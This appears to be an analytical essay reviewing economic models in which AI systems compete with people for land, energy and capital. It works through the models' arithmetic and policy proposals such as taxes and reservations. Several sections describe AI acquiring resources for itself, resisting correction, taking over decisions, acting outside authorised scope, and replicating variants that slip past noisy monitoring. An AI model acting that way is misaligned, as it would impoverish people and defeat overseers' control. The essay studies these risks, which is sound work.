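Machines and people compete for resources in fixed supply, such as land and energy. Machines keep getting better at turning these resources into output and people don't, so machines can pay more for them. In *What if humans are no longer earth's most intelligent beings?*, Newman (2018) reports Korinek's view that even AI systems that respected human life would probably use a lot of land and energy, which would raise prices and make people poorer.

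The first condition seems stricter than necessary, at least in the example with one piece of land. If people keep half the rent, the economy supports 0.93 humans when A_m is 4, slightly fewer than without machines. But it supports 2 when A_m is 10 and about 19 when A_m is 100, because rent rises with output. People need only a share of the land that doesn't shrink faster than machines improve. Halving a small share while machine productivity doubles leaves the human population about the same.

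The proposition is therefore mostly a claim about people losing their land, and a lot depends on how that would happen. Korinek lists several ways. Under existing property rights, machines might start with some wealth or accumulate it because they are more productive or more patient than people. (*Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (2026) considers an economy in which humans and machines accumulate capital in parallel.) Machines might also take the land outside those rights, by outwitting the owners or using force.

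The second condition would hold if, for example, machines ran on desert sunlight and people lived off farmland. It looks fragile, since anything that can generate electricity or hold a building is useful to both. The third condition is the bottleneck from Aghion and colleagues' model, which here would protect people. If only people could repair power lines, machines would have to keep enough people fed to do it, until a machine learned the job.

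The proposition's equations would be the same if the competitor were a group of people who had used their wealth to enhance their bodies and minds, and whose upkeep absorbed more and more resources. Unenhanced people would then lose out to other humans instead of machines. Korinek cites the historian Yuval Harari's division of a future humanity into "the gods" and "the useless".

### Whether trade still helps people

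Comparative advantage is economists' standard answer to worries about competitors who are better at everything. Suppose a machine can make 100 chips or 50 meals an hour, and a person can make one chip or two meals. The machine is better at both, but it gives up two chips for each meal it makes, while the person gives up only half a chip. If they trade one meal for one chip, both gain. The person cooks two meals and trades them for two chips, twice what she could make herself.

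This is correct, but it doesn't guarantee a living. If she needs the equivalent of five chips an hour to survive, getting two instead of one still isn't enough. In the last row of the table, a person who found work would earn an eighth of what she needed.

Comparative advantage also takes ownership as given. The person can sell meals only while she can get the ingredients, and machines may bid up the price of the land where those ingredients grow. People who own land are much better off because they can always farm it without machines, much like the workers in Restrepo's separate zone. In the example, a tenth of the land farmed this way supports at least a tenth of the original population, whatever the machines do with the rest.

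In *Artificial Superintelligence May be Useless*, Cai, Lu and colleagues (2026) reach a gloomier conclusion about trade using a different model. A fixed amount of money circulates among agents, and each agent decides how to divide its spending between others and its own production. An agent keeps the money it spends on itself. The agents care about their average well-being in the long run.

Suppose a dollar spent on your own production is worth 1 to you, a dollar spent on the machine's products is worth 1.8, and the machine spends all its money on you. If you buy nothing from it, you eventually hold all the money and get 1 per period. If you buy everything from it, you each end up with half the money, so you get half of 1.8, or 0.9. You are better off not buying, even though the machine's products are worth 80% more per dollar. This is why Cai and colleagues find that an agent buys from the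 machine in equilibrium only if doing so at least doubles the value the agent gets per dollar.

No trade at all is always an equilibrium in the two-agent model, even when trade would make both sides much better off. With three or more agents, Cai and colleagues find equilibria in which the most powerful agents contribute nothing to the weaker ones, because the weaker ones don't buy from them. (Their abstract claims this for some equilibria, while the introduction claims it for any.)

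I would not lean on this result, and the reason is the prices.

In the model, a dollar buys the same amount however the money is distributed. In an actual market, a seller who is short of money lowers her prices and wins back customers. Without that adjustment, agents hoard money they would otherwise spend on better products. Korinek's concern still applies when prices are flexible, because the harm comes from the rising price of land.

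### What machines already absorb

Korinek also tried to measure how much of the economy already goes to machines, using the US national accounts for the second quarter of 2018. On the income side, he counts the wear on buildings and equipment as the machines' part, which was $3.3 trillion of a gross national product of $20.7 trillion, or 16%. On the spending side, he counts investment, which was $3.6 trillion of a GDP of $20.4 trillion, or 18%. Human consumption was 68%, and government spending, which he treats as shared, was 17%. (These add up to more than 100%, presumably because the country imported more than it exported.)

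Korinek thinks his 18% figure severely understates what machines absorb, because firms record most such spending as a running cost. An electricity bill for servers, for instance, counts as neither consumption nor investment. But the figure also includes many things unrelated to intelligent machines, such as new houses. Epoch AI's figure for AI computing infrastructure is 1.4%, less than a tenth of Korinek's. His figure is more useful for showing that such accounts can be done than for measuring how much AI absorbs.

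He also argues that the rate of growth differs between entities that need different goods. Suppose total income rises by 4% in a year in which the goods people buy get 2% more expensive and the goods machines need get 20% cheaper. Income has then grown by about 2% measured in human goods and by 30% measured in machine goods. According to an article from the Darden School of Business, Korinek estimated that the machine economy had grown at double-digit rates over the previous decade while the human economy had almost stagnated. The article doesn't include his method, and cheap computers also benefit the people who use them.

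Korinek saw other signs in rising programmer wages and Silicon Valley land prices, the falling labour share, and the growing savings of technology companies. These trends fit his model, but they also fit ordinary explanations, such as monopoly power, that don't require machines to have goals of their own.

### Incomes, reservations and harvests

Korinek proposes three kinds of policy. A government could pay everyone a subsistence income. It could give people restricted property rights over some land and energy, which he calls a human reservation. Or it could steer technological progress.

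In the one-land example, the income is affordable and becomes more so as A_m rises. To keep the human population at its pre-machine level, the government has to transfer 28% of output if A_m is 4, about 10% if it is 10, and 1% if it is 100. Raising the money need not discourage production. Korinek notes in his August 2018 slides that a tax on land or other irreproducible resources causes no distortion, since nobody can respond by making less land. The difficulty is political, because someone has to collect the tax every year from the landholders, however powerful they have become.

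A reservation avoids the yearly transfer. People could use their land and energy but not sell them, because a very good offer from a machine could tempt one generation to sell what the next would need. The half-the-rent calculation above suggests that a fairly small reservation could support many people, if the machines kept respecting it.

In *Public Finance in the Age of AI*, Korinek and Lockwood consider a case where autonomous systems produce most of the value and also absorb a growing share of it. Taxes on human consumption would then raise too little, so the paper treats taxing the machines as a harvesting problem, like fishing. Suppose the machines are worth 100 and grow by 20% a year if left alone. People could take 20 every year and leave the stock at 100. Or they could take 5% of the stock each year, which would yield 5 at first, more than 20 after about ten years and 80 after twenty.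 Korinek and Lockwood therefore find that the right tax depends on how patient people are. Like the other policies, this tax depends on people still being able to tax the machines when the time comes.

### Whether machines can have goals

A sceptic would say that all of this depends on a figure of speech, because a server owns nothing and wants nothing. Somebody pays for its electricity and can stop paying. On this view, a server uses electricity for itself only in the sense that a car uses petrol for itself, and the 18% of GDP is what people spend on tools.

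Korinek's first reply is that the model depends only on how machines behave. In his 2019 slides, he borrows a definition from evolutionary psychology in which an agent is a construct of our minds. We attribute a goal to something because this helps us predict what it will do. By that standard, bees, bee colonies and human organs can all be agents. Economists do much the same when they infer consumers' preferences from their purchases. Nobody supposes a computer virus has a soul, but it takes over processors and copies itself.

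This deals with the virus but not the car. A fleet of cars also absorbs resources and grows according to some law, so Korinek's equation fits both. But the fleet stops growing when its owner wants no more cars, while the virus keeps growing whatever its owner wants. G(x) has no term for the owner's decision, so the equation can't distinguish a machine that somebody controls from one that nobody does. The Darden School of Business' *The Rise of Artificially Intelligent Agents* uses a stricter definition that requires an agent to be autonomous and driven by goals, but those are the properties in dispute.

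Corporations answer the point about ownership better, because the law lets them own land and sign contracts even though they have no feelings either. They spend heavily on maintaining and improving themselves, and shareholders have only limited control. Korinek sees firms like Google and Facebook as the closest thing so far to artificially intelligent agents. *AI and the Economics of Decision-Making* (Korinek 2026) groups corporations with governments and markets as artificial entities that developed "interests of their own". A machine wouldn't need legal title to property if it made the decisions for a company that owned the property.

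He also suggests that machines could collect agency rents, the extra benefits a manager can take because owners can't watch everything she does. But a manager's larger office or private jet is enjoyed by a person, and a company's savings still belong to its shareholders on paper. Corporations are therefore evidence that owners can lose control, but not yet that they can lose it to machines.

The third reply is about instrumental goals, which are goals that help achieve almost any other goal. The computer scientist Steve Omohundro (2008) and the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2014) argued that a sufficiently intelligent system will try to preserve itself, improve itself and acquire resources, whatever its final goal. A system that schedules deliveries can't schedule them if someone turns it off, and it may schedule them better with more computers. In Bostrom's example, a machine meant to make paperclips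 turns everything it can reach into paperclips.

The argument is strongest for goals with no natural end. A program that only has to add up a column of figures gains nothing from owning land. Even an open-ended goal leads to unlimited accumulation only if more resources keep helping and the machine can get them with little expense, effort or risk of being caught. The argument also doesn't establish everything Korinek's model assumes. Instrumental goals explain why a machine would seek resources, but human income falls short of output only if the machine also keeps them or spends them on something its owner doesn't want. A trading program, for example, may gather as much money as it can and pass all of it to its owner.

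Experiments can make that distinction harder to draw. In *AI Agent Economics* (2026), simulated agents acquired and traded resources without economic instructions, but the set-up gave them a reason to do so because they needed energy to keep running.

Korinek says most AI systems haven't reached the stage his model describes. In his 2026 slides, he distinguishes AI that calculates, AI that advises, AI that makes decisions towards objectives people have set, and AI that interprets or sets the objectives itself. He thinks we are moving quickly from advice to delegated decisions. In *An Economy of AI Agents* (2025), Hadfield and Koh likewise say that agents able to carry out long, complex tasks with little direct oversight may spread across the economy in the coming decade.

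In August 2026, OpenAI and METR published reports on AI agents that had acted outside their authorised scope. The reports are evidence against the fixed-goal assumption, because the agents did things their owner had not approved and did not want. They are much weaker evidence that machines will use resources for themselves, as in Korinek's model, because an agent can break rules to complete an assigned task and have no lasting aims once the task is over. Agents would move along the absorption frontier only if they held on to resources against their owners' wishes, and used them to maintain or multiply themselves, for long enough to affect what is left for people.

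## Growth when machines own part of the capital

In Korinek's example, land is in fixed supply, so whatever machines take is lost to people. But an economy can build more factories, robots and computers. If machines own some of this capital, output can grow quickly while human income grows slowly or falls. In *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI*, the economists Jakub Growiec, Klaus Prettner and Maciej Szkróbka offer a framework that distinguishes output from human income.

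### From scarce people to scarce hardware

Their production function is

Y = F(K, G(H, AI))

K is physical capital, including robots and the computers that AI runs on. H is human mental work, and AI is the work done by software. G combines H and AI into the total thinking used in production. Physical capital and thinking are complements because neither robots nor instructions can produce anything without the other.

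AI begins as a tool that people use. Later it does some essential tasks alone, while other essential tasks still need people. Eventually, transformative AI (TAI) can do every economically valuable task without people. Until then, human work is the bottleneck, as in Aghion and colleagues' model, and people keep a share of income. Once TAI arrives, hardware becomes the bottleneck and physical capital's share of income approaches one.

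An example with invented numbers shows why the software doesn't get the income. Capital is fixed at 100, the elasticity of substitution between capital and thinking is 0.5, and total thinking is the sum of human and AI thinking.

| Thinking by people | Thinking by AI | Output | Income of physical capital | Income of AI software | Wages |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0 | 100 | 50 | 0 | 50 |
| 100 | 900 | 182 | 165 | 15 | 1.7 |
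| 100 | 9,900 | 198 | 196 | 1.9 | 0.02 |

Software earns a lot while it is fairly scarce but very little once it is plentiful. (Wages collapse this fast only because nobody builds more capital.) An AI that keeps only its software's earnings therefore ends up with almost nothing, and it has to own hardware to keep a large share of the economy.

In the paper's baseline, capital and thinking also grow at the same rate in the long run. Taken literally, that would keep capital's share constant at some level below one. The share approaches one only if software keeps improving faster than people or machines can build hardware, which is a plausible but additional assumption.

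### Income that leaves the population

Leaving out taxes and transfers, the income equation is

Human income = (1 − ζ_K) × capital income + wages + (1 − ζ_AI) × software income

The fraction ζ goes to someone outside the population. For the world as a whole, the fixed-goal assumption means that both fractions are zero.

In the middle row of the table, output has risen from 100 to 182. If machines keep everything their software earns but own no hardware, people get 167. If machines also own half of the hardware, people get only 84, less than before AI arrived. GDP would grow by 82% in both cases.

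Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka also wrote the equation with foreign investors in mind. They point out that for inequality within a country, it makes no difference whether profits go abroad or to an autonomous AI, because in both cases the money is produced at home but nobody at home receives it.

When machines take over capital, inequality between people can fall without anyone becoming better off. Suppose one person gets 90 from capital and 10 in wages, and another gets only 10 in wages. If machines take over two thirds of the capital, the first person's income falls to 40 and the second person's stays at 10. The ratio between their incomes drops from 10 to 1 to 4 to 1, while their combined income falls from 110 to 50. This effect depends on people having wages or some other evenly spread income. If everyone lived on capital alone and machines took half of each person's holdings, inequality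 would not change.

The comparison with foreigners works less well for the world economy. A dividend paid abroad is still some person's income, which that person's government can tax, but income that an AI keeps for its own purposes is not any person's income.

### One economy or two

In the aligned case, people own all the hardware. Growth accelerates, nearly all income comes from capital, and the only question is which people own the capital.

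Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka contrast this with a "dual human–TAI economy", in which AI controls its own earnings. Managers might hand over that control because competitors do, or the AI might take it. The AI could then operate through legal personhood, through human front men or illegally. As long as it respects people's property, both sides accumulate capital. But the AI's capital grows faster, so ζ_K rises towards one. The human economy becomes a shrinking share of a fast-growing total economy.

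People's incomes don't have to fall as their share shrinks. When hardware is the bottleneck, each unit produces about the same amount however many there are, so machines that build more don't make people's hardware less productive. People become poorer only if something else goes wrong. Land, energy or minerals might run short, as in Korinek's model, or the AI might stop respecting human property. The paper treats the second possibility as a separate scenario, in which AI sets human incomes as it likes, "potentially at zero".

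### Goals in the equations

Growiec and Prettner (2026), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, go further and write an AI's goals into the model. P(doom) is the informal name for the probability that AI leads to human extinction or a comparable catastrophe. They build it from four probabilities: that TAI arrives (p1), that it takes over the most important decisions (p2), that its goals conflict with human flourishing (p3), and that goals which were good at first later go wrong and the AI resists correction (p4). Then

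p(doom) = p1 × p2 × p3 + p1 × p2 × (1 − p3) × p4

If all four probabilities are 50%, p(doom) is 19%. It is also about 20% if TAI is certain to arrive, p2 and p3 are 30%, and p4 is 50%. But the economic outlook is quite different, because in the first case there is a 50% chance that TAI never arrives.

After a takeover, the AI decides how to divide output between consumption and new capital. An aligned AI maximises people's welfare from consumption, C, subject to

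Growth of capital = Y − C − wear

If an AI's goal is to make paperclips, for example, it solves the same problem with paperclips in place of consumption, C. The equations for output and capital don't change, so the economy can grow just as fast while people get nothing.

An AI's goal can also be nearly right. It might maximise most of what people consume but leave out something they need to live, such as fresh water. Supplying water uses resources and adds nothing to its goal, so it supplies none. It might instead count something lethal as consumption, such as a new addictive drug. Or it might pursue the right goal but overlook dangers that build up as the economy grows.

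Growiec and Prettner assume growth of 1.75% a year without a takeover and about 20–30% with one, and they test values from 5% to 40%. The gap is large because they count political, military and managerial decisions as production tasks, so people limit growth as long as they keep making those decisions. This is the most debatable step in the paper, because people might delegate almost every decision and still keep the power to reverse any of them. It also fits poorly with the redistribution paper, where a fully automated economy grows fast while human governments still set its taxes.

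### How much risk the growth would be worth

The paper then models how much risk of extinction a benevolent planner would accept for faster growth. The answer depends mostly on the coefficient of risk aversion, which measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value. As consumption grows, welfare can rise without limit if the coefficient is 1, but it has an upper bound if the coefficient is above 1.

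These are the results for 30% growth after a takeover and a 3% discount rate. The last column is a recalculation, explained below.

| Risk aversion | Earliest acceptable date of certain extinction | Acceptable chance of immediate extinction | The same chance with a higher minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 42 years after takeover | 45% | 68% |
| 1.5 | 196 years | 0.28% | 9% |
| 2 | 379 years | 0.001% | 1.2% |

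(The paper's text gives the 0.28% as 0.0028%, but its table has a probability of 0.0028.)

The very low figures depend heavily on the units. The model measures consumption as a multiple of the minimum a person needs to live. Working backwards from the published results gives a starting value of about 47,000 at all three levels of risk aversion, which looks like yearly consumption in dollars divided by a minimum of one dollar a year. On that scale, with a risk-aversion coefficient of 1.5, people today already have 99.5% of the maximum possible welfare, so even explosive growth would add almost nothing.

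The last column applies the same formulas with a minimum of $1,000 a year. The planner would then accept a 9% chance of immediate extinction instead of 0.28%, and certain extinction after 81 years instead of 196. The claim that a planner would accept almost no risk no longer holds, but there is still a case for spending heavily on safety, since many of the expert estimates of p(doom) that Growiec and Prettner list are well above 9%.

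These calculations also assume that people either get the whole benefit or die from misalignment. In the dual economy, an AI can have its own goals and leave people alive with a small share of the capital, and the size of that share depends largely on saving.

### One per cent of the capital

Suppose an owner starts with 1% of all capital, and its holdings grow a few percentage points a year faster than everyone else's. The following figures are simple arithmetic with continuous compounding and do not appear in any of the papers.

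| Years | Share if holdings grow 5 points faster | Share if holdings grow 20 points faster |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 1% |
| 10 | 1.6% | 7% |
| 23 | 3% | 50% |
| 50 | 11% | 99.6% |
| 92 | 50% | almost 100% |

The starting share matters much less than the difference in growth rates. An owner who started with 0.1% would reach a half share about 46 years later in the slower case and 12 in the faster one.

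Differences in saving alone could produce such gaps, and they matter more when growth is rapid. If capital earns 30% a year and a machine reinvests all its returns, its holdings grow by 30%. People who spend a sixth of their returns see their capital grow by 25%, so the gap is 5 points. If they spend two thirds, the gap is 20 points. In a slower economy with returns of 5%, the gap could reach 5 points only if people spent all their returns.

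In the 20-point case, people have lost half of the economy after 23 years, but they have about ten times the capital they started with and can spend ten times as much. Whether that is a disaster depends on whether people care about their income or their share, and the share probably matters for power even if everyone is rich.

### Patient people

The same arithmetic applies when all the owners are people. Trammell and Patel (2025), in *Capital in the 22nd Century*, start from the economist Thomas Piketty's claim that wealth concentrates because the rich save more and earn higher returns. They think he was wrong about the past because, when capital needs workers, accumulating more of it lowers its return and raises wages. This limits inequality, but full automation removes that limit.

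The Gini coefficient measures inequality on a scale from 0, where everyone has the same, to 1, where one person has everything. In the United States it is 0.42 for income before redistribution, 0.75 for wealth and probably well over 0.9 for shares in public companies. If all income came from capital and everybody saved at the same rate and earned the same return, the coefficient for income might settle at about 0.95. The highest income coefficient on record for any country is 0.63, in South Africa in 2014. If some people kept saving more than others, inequality would keep rising beyond 0.95.

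In the long run, almost everything belongs to those who started out richest, save the most, take the right amount of risk and can commit themselves and their heirs to keep doing so. The right amount of risk is roughly the amount that maximises the expected logarithm of wealth, which is known as the Kelly rule. For example, if a bet pays even money and wins 60% of the time, someone who stakes 20% of their wealth each round gains about 2% a round in the long run, while someone who stakes 40% slowly loses money.

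Nothing on that list requires the owner to be human. A machine could be more patient than a person, and Trammell and Patel note that it may be much easier to bind AI agents to a policy. In their account, family fortunes shrink mainly when an heir squanders them, and a machine needn't have heirs. But they treat AI as something people own. In their scenario, everyone with the same budget gets equally good AI investment advice, which is true only if the adviser works for the client.

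A reader disputes this in a comment beneath the essay, arguing that when technology changes quickly, new kinds of capital keep appearing, and AI systems will know which ones matter before people do. People who hold a bit of everything on today's markets would then miss much of the growth, and their share would fall towards zero even though nobody took anything from them. This is a reasonable argument for why returns might differ, but it still assumes that AI systems invest for themselves.

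### When automation can pay for itself

In *Automation, Savings, and Breakaway to a Post-Labour Economy*, Edhan and Hellman (2026) study when automation can continue without workers' savings. Their "artificial labour" does a worker's job, but people can own it and build more of it. "Breakaway" happens when savings from the income of capital and artificial labour cover all the investment that further automation requires.

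Suppose output is 100, of which capital earns 30, artificial labour 10 and workers 60. Owners receive the income from capital and artificial labour and save 40% of it, or 16. Workers save 10% of theirs, or 6. If automation needs 20 of investment, it depends partly on workers' savings. If more automation then moves 15 of income from workers to artificial labour, owners save 22, and automation can continue without workers' savings.

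Breakaway doesn't require output to rise. If output fell to 95 after the shift, with the same division of income, owners would still save about 21. Edhan and Hellman prove more generally that automation can increase its own funding while making the economy less productive, as long as it moves enough income to owners.

More artificial labour reduces workers' total income only if the elasticity of substitution between human and artificial labour is above 1/α, where α is capital's share of income. If α is 30%, the threshold is 3.3. Near full automation, workers' total income may also fall mainly because fewer jobs are left. A job with five essential tasks stays human until machines can do all five. If the tasks are independent, people keep 41% of such jobs when machines can do 90% of all tasks, and 5% when machines can do 99%. Those who keep their jobs may earn at least as much as before.

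All the savers here are people, so breakaway means independence from workers but not from humans. In this framework, an AI that kept and reinvested all its earnings would need less automation before it could do without workers' savings. In the example before the shift, artificial labour earns 10 and its owners save 4. If it saved all 10 itself, savings outside the workforce would rise from 16 to 22, and breakaway would happen at once.

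### The case for treating AI as property

The sceptical reply to Korinek, that a server owns nothing, applies here too. If AI remains legal property, a rising capital share only affects how income is divided among people. Albrecht (2026), in *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?*, discusses Trammell and Patel's essay in these terms. He raises issues such as how easily machines replace workers, how fast equipment wears out and who really pays a tax, none of which requires a machine to own anything. Human ownership is an easy assumption to leave unstated, and Zvi complains in *Dos Capital* that such debates often rest on unstated assumptions.

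The property view is right about today's economy, and anyone who predicts that ζ_K will rise has to show how an AI could hold on to wealth for years while courts, auditors and owners fail to recover it or choose not to. However, an AI that runs a company can control property without legally owning it. If it reinvests all the profits instead of paying dividends, the shareholders benefit only if they can replace the AI or get their money out when they ask.

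### Which policies depend on human ownership

Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka compare policies, assuming that people avoid an AI takeover. Under that assumption, only policies aimed at physical capital keep working. A government can tax capital and pay everyone an equal income that rises with the capital stock, or it can give everyone a stake in the capital itself, called universal basic capital, which people must not be able to sell. A tax on AI software, such as a charge per token, helps at first but becomes less effective as software's share of income shrinks. Governments could also sell permits to build computers and robots. These permits would be harder to evade because the owner pays before building anything.

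If machines own capital, such policies can also raise people's total income, but only with money taken from the machines. In the earlier case where output is 182, machines own half the hardware and people receive 84, a 40% tax on people's capital income moves 33 from rich people to poor people and leaves the total at 84. The same tax on the income from the machines' half raises the total to 117.

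| Policy | If people own all the capital | If machines own a growing part |
|---|---|---|
| Capital tax that funds an equal income | Narrows the gap in incomes | Raises total human income only if governments can collect it from machines |
| Universal basic capital | Narrows the gap in ownership and income | Covers a shrinking part of the economy unless people's stakes grow as fast as the machines' |
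| Consumption tax | Narrows incomes, but less than a capital tax | Misses whatever machines use for themselves |
| Inheritance tax | Breaks up large fortunes | Misses an owner that never dies |
| Minimum spending rule | Stops the most patient savers from outgrowing everyone else | Fails if a machine's spending consists of more computers |

Trammell and Patel propose the last two for human owners. Even for them, they worry that some people would meet a spending rule by buying things that are really investments, such as research. For a machine that wants more computing power, spending and investment may be impossible to tell apart.

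Capital is already hard to tax when people own it, because they can put new investment in another country. Suppose two countries start with equal amounts of capital that doesn't wear out, and owners reinvest all their returns in the one with the lower tax. If capital earns 5% a year, the lower-tax country has twice as much capital as the other after about eight years. At 100%, this takes less than a year. Trammell and Patel add that robot factories might eventually operate in international waters or in space, where no country can tax them.

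To keep the machines' share of capital from rising, a government would have to tax their capital at about 5% a year if it grows 5 percentage points faster than people's, and about 20% if it grows 20 points faster. With returns of 30%, the tax would take a sixth of the machines' earnings in the first case and two thirds in the second. It would be easiest to collect at the start, when the machines own 1% of the capital, but that is also when there is least reason to think it is necessary.

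## Ely and Szentes's model of machines that copy themselves

In Korinek's model people become poor by losing their land, and in the dual economy they fall behind because machines accumulate capital faster. Ely and Szentes (2024), in *Natural Selection of Artificial Intelligence*, describe an economy in which people own everything and can still end up with nothing to consume. Its machines build more machines, and each new machine runs its builder's software. Software that leads to more copies of itself therefore spreads, whether or not it is useful to people.

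The software of machines in this economy contains only a rule for dividing output between new machines and goods for people, and the owners can't change the rule. The machines don't own property, bargain or save. This small departure from the fixed-goal assumption has large effects.

### The best number of machines

Firms produce output from hardware, H, and electricity, E. Each unit of output can become either one consumption good or one unit of hardware. Hardware lasts for one round of production, or generation, and people consume whatever is left after replacing it:

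C = F(H, E) − H

The economy has a fixed supply of electricity, E = 1, so more hardware means less electricity for each machine. Ely and Szentes don't specify F. The numbers below come from an illustrative formula that isn't in their paper:

F(H, E) = 2HE / (H + E)

All totals are in millions, so there are a million units of electricity.

| Machines | Output | Left for consumption |
|---|---|---|
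| 0.20 | 0.33 | 0.13 |
| 0.41 | 0.59 | 0.17 |
| 0.60 | 0.75 | 0.15 |
| 0.80 | 0.89 | 0.09 |
| 1.00 | 1.00 | 0 |

Consumption is highest with 0.41 million machines, where one more machine adds exactly one unit to output. With a million machines, output is 71% higher, but all of it goes into replacing them.

The formula breaks the paper's Inada conditions, which would make the very first bit of hardware infinitely productive. Here it produces at most 2 units of output per unit of hardware. But no formula can satisfy all of Ely and Szentes's assumptions, because they also assume that doubling both inputs doubles output and that a single machine's output has an upper limit however much electricity it gets. Together, these two assumptions limit the productivity of the first bit of hardware. The inconsistency seems harmless, since the results need only that an extra machine adds more than one unit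 at first and less than one eventually.

### A market with software in it

In a competitive equilibrium, firms maximise profit at the going prices and supply equals demand in every market. Profits are zero, because otherwise firms would enter or leave. If people choose how to divide output, the market has only one equilibrium, which is the efficient one. In the example, a unit of electricity costs 0.17. A firm with one machine buys 2.41 units for 0.41 and produces 1.41 units of output. It uses one unit to replace the machine and sells the other 0.41, which just covers the electricity bill. People own the electricity, so they can buy all the consumption goods with what firms pay for it.

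Ely and Szentes then let software fix the division. They describe each machine by a number, h. The machine puts its first h units of output into copies of itself and everything after that into consumption goods. This is what different types do with 2.41 units of electricity:

| Type (h) | Copies | Consumption goods |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.80 | 0.61 |
| 1 | 1.00 | 0.41 |
| 1.2 | 1.20 | 0.21 |
| 2 | 1.41 | 0 |

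The firm still chooses how much electricity each machine gets, and can give it none. Ely and Szentes think this is the best case for people, because people can always unplug a machine.

In equilibrium the typical machine must make exactly one copy, or the number of machines would change. Type 1 does that and puts everything else into consumption, so people would want this type.

An equilibrium can satisfy all these conditions and still be fragile. Suppose a copying error slightly changes the software of a few machines, too few to affect any price. Ely and Szentes count the copies of this variant in the next generation and the one after that. The equilibrium is evolutionarily stable if no variant can multiply faster than the ordinary machines, even if some multiply equally fast.

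### When buyers can read the software

If buyers know each machine's type, every type can have its own price. Ely and Szentes show that the market is then efficient and, at some prices, also stable.

If nobody will pay for the copies made by a stray machine of type 1.2, its owner can sell only the 0.21 units of consumption goods it makes, which doesn't cover its electricity bill of 0.41. Using less electricity doesn't help, because the machine makes its copies before it makes consumption goods. So the owner unplugs it, and the variant dies out.

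But suppose the copies sell for the normal price of 1. The machine then brings in 1.41, with 0.21 from consumption goods and 1.20 from copies, which is the same as an ordinary machine. Its owner keeps it running, and the variant grows by 20% a generation. Both sets of prices are consistent with equilibrium because a copy's value depends on what its own copies will sell for. The paper's stable case sets the price of every type above 1 at zero, but the definition of equilibrium doesn't require that price.

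The price also has to drop very suddenly. A machine of type 1.01 falls only 0.01 short of covering its electricity bill, so its owner will run it if the copies sell for more than about 1% of the normal price. So transparency makes a stable, efficient market possible but doesn't guarantee one.

### When all machines look alike

If buyers can't tell types apart, every machine sells for the same price and gets the same amount of electricity. Any type above 1 then spreads. The fastest-growing type makes only machines and grows by 41% a generation, so it doubles every two generations.

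Suppose 1% of machines are of this kind. Firms keep 0.41 million machines running and scrap the surplus without knowing which are which. Consumption then falls as follows:

| Generation | Share of machines that make only machines | Consumption |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 0.170 |
| 5 | 5% | 0.162 |
| 10 | 24% | 0.130 |
| 15 | 65% | 0.061 |
| 20 | 91% | 0.015 |

(Consumption follows almost exactly the same path if firms instead spread the electricity over all the machines.)

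The market has one other equilibrium, with a million machines that each get one unit of electricity, make one copy and produce nothing else. This equilibrium is stable because each machine's total output is one unit, so no variant can make more than one copy. Consumption and the prices of electricity and machines are all zero.

People still own every machine and all the electricity, which is the scarce resource here, but the electricity is worth nothing because no machine turns it into anything they want. In Korinek's machine-only economy, by contrast, the machines collected the land rent. Legal ownership protects people's income only if they can also find a machine that works for them.

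Electricity is free in this equilibrium, so a firm could give some machines extra power and see whether any produce consumption goods. It might find one, because variants of type 1 keep pace with the others and a few could well exist. Firms in the model don't try this because they believe every machine is of the type that makes only machines.

### A noisy count of copies

Ely and Szentes consider the most realistic case to be an intermediate one, in which people can't predict what software will do but can observe roughly what it did. Before buying a machine, the buyer sees a count of the copies its producer made, with a random error between −a and a. If a is 0.1, an ordinary machine gives counts between 0.9 and 1.1. A machine of type 1.05 gives counts between 0.95 and 1.15, so only a count above 1.1 proves that it didn't come from an ordinary machine.

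To favour people as much as possible, suppose they destroy every copy with a count above the normal range. The variant makes h copies, and they survive if the random error is no more than 1 + a − h. Its growth factor per generation is therefore at least

h × G(1 + a − h)

where G is the probability that the error is no larger than the number in brackets. The variant grows if the result is above 1.

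An ordinary machine, with h = 1, has a growth factor of exactly 1. If h rises by a small amount d, the machine makes d more copies, but the chance of detection rises by about g × d, where g is the probability density of the error at its upper end. The growth factor is then roughly 1 + d × (1 − g). If errors close to the maximum are very rare, g is zero and the variant grows. Ely and Szentes conclude that the efficient market is unstable however precise the count is, and that only the equilibrium with zero consumption is stable.

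This result is about variants that differ only slightly from the original, because a machine that made 20% more copies would be easy to catch. A machine that makes 0.1% more copies has a small advantage, but its risk of detection is even smaller.

### How fast a hidden variant grows

The growth factor can be worked out for particular kinds of noise, which the paper does not do. Suppose the error has a triangular distribution, most likely to be near zero and steadily less likely towards either end. These are the results for the fastest-growing variant if people destroy everything they detect:

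| Largest error in the count (a) | Copies made by the fastest variant | Growth per generation | Generations to double |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1.038 | 1.9% | 36 |
| 0.1 | 1.010 | 0.5% | 140 |
| 0.05 | 1.0025 | 0.12% | 560 |
| 0.01 | 1.0001 | 0.005% | 14,000 |

Halving the error makes the invasion about four times slower, so better monitoring can delay it for a long time, although it never makes the market stable in this example. The delay in years depends on the length of a generation. If machines last five years, 140 generations take 700 years, but if software copies itself to new machines every month, they take less than 12 years.

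A slight variant can still drive consumption to zero because nobody scraps the surplus machines. Machines of type 1.01 multiply by 1% a generation until each gets only enough electricity to replace itself. If people could scrap machines for free, a market with only type 1.01 would still provide 0.167 units of consumption, just 2.4% below the best level. Further variants could then invade that market in the same way, so consumption would fall in many small steps. Ely and Szentes mention free disposal in a footnote and say it would leave their analysis qualitatively the same. That seems right about where consumption ends up, but a society that lost 2.4% at a time would have many chances to react.

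### The shape of the error matters

The proof requires the density of the error to be zero at the upper end of the error's range. Ely and Szentes say this follows from the density being continuous, but it follows only if the density is also continuous at that endpoint.

Uniform noise, where every error between −0.1 and 0.1 is equally likely, doesn't meet this requirement, because its density is 5 right up to the maximum error. A machine that makes 1.01 copies then has a 5% chance of detection. If people destroy the copies they detect, its growth factor is 1.01 × 0.95, or about 0.96, so this variant shrinks by about 4% a generation. Every other variant that makes more than one copy also shrinks. The proof therefore doesn't apply to uniform noise with a maximum error below 0.5. The claim that no degree of precision helps is true for errors that taper off, as many measurement errors do, but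 not for all errors.

The opposite problem arises with bell-shaped noise, which has no maximum. Any count is then possible for an ordinary machine, however unlikely. Buyers in the model are certain that all machines are ordinary, so they treat a count of 1.41 as a very rare error, even if errors are typically 0.01. Real buyers would be more likely to suspect that the machine was not ordinary. In the model, the type that makes only machines therefore grows by 41% a generation, as it would without monitoring.

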